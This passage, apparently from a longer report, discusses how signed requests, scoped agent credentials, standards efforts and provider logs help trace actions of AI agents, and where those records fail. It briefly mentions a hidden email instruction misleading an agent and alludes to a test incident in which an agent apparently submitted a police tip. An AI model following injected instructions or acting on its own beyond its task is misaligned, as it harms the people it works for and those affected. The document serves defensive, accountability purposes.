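A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's private key signed a request to the site within the stated period. This is much stronger evidence than a user-agent header, which anyone can type. The signature does not show which model the agent runs on, who gave it the task or whether the task was honest. The site also needs to know who owns the key, since an attacker can register a new domain and publish a key there. A basic signature covers the destination but not necessarily the text the agent submits, so a police tip form would need the operator to sign a digest of the text as well.

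Signatures protect an operator against imitation much better than they protect a website against attack. A rival cannot pose as a company that signs its agents' requests without stealing the key or taking over an agent. In the earlier arithmetic, the share of copies that fool the defender falls to roughly the rate of such thefts and takeovers. But an attacker who wants to stay anonymous can leave its requests unsigned. A company also cannot clear itself by pointing out that an attack was unsigned, because it could have switched signing off.

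Delegated credentials supply another part of the chain. If an employee of the electricity company gives an agent their password so that it can summarise overdue accounts, the company's logs will record the agent's actions as the employee's. If the company's login system instead issues the agent its own credential, valid for one afternoon and only for reading overdue accounts, the logs can show which agent acted and on whose behalf. An instruction hidden in an email could still mislead the agent, but the credential would not let it copy anything beyond those accounts.

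The technical basis for signed requests is further along than the rules for using it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published HTTP Message Signatures, the general signing method, in February 2024. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google drafted Web Bot Auth, which builds on that method, and the IETF formed a working group in 2025 to develop a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests the same year.

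The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started later, publishing a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards to their agents. Among other things, it asked for advice on keeping tamper-proof logs and on tying an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. NIST also launched a wider initiative on standards for AI agents that month. The concept paper focused on agents that organisations run themselves. A public tip form has a different problem, because its visitors are strangers and many have good reasons to stay anonymous.

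### Where the records run out

Attackers can steal keys and accounts. TigerMilk signed its malware with a stolen certificate, and someone who steals a company's access to an AI model can use that company's account to run an attack. The provider's logs will then accurately record the attacker's instructions, but under the wrong customer's name. An unusual location or a sudden change in the type of work may expose the theft. Keys that expire quickly, or that never leave a secure chip, limit how long a thief can use them.

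An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no provider logs. Investigators have to rely on the methods they use against human attackers, such as tracing whoever rented the computer. A group more careful than the four that CrowdStrike studied would leave them only evidence from the victims.

A provider that has logs may refuse to share them, or may be in a country that protects the attacker. Requests for evidence from abroad can take months. The provider may also be the responsible party, as Anthropic was in Philadelphia, so the public depends on it to investigate itself. Outside reviewers reduce that problem. AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review its incident. A provider could also deposit a cryptographic digest of its logs with an outside body each day, so that anyone could detect later changes. This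 would not reveal an entry that was already false when the digest was made.

More complete records also mean less privacy. Most of the conversations in a provider's logs belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and a thief or a government could misuse them. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider does not keep their conversations. Signatures raise a similar concern, because a separate key for each user would let websites recognise the same person across sites. One key for all of an operator's users avoids this, but a website would then have to ask the operator which user was responsible.

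Deleting data sooner protects honest users but can erase the only evidence of an incident that nobody has noticed yet. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 60 days, it would not have found the Philadelphia tip, which it discovered on day 72.
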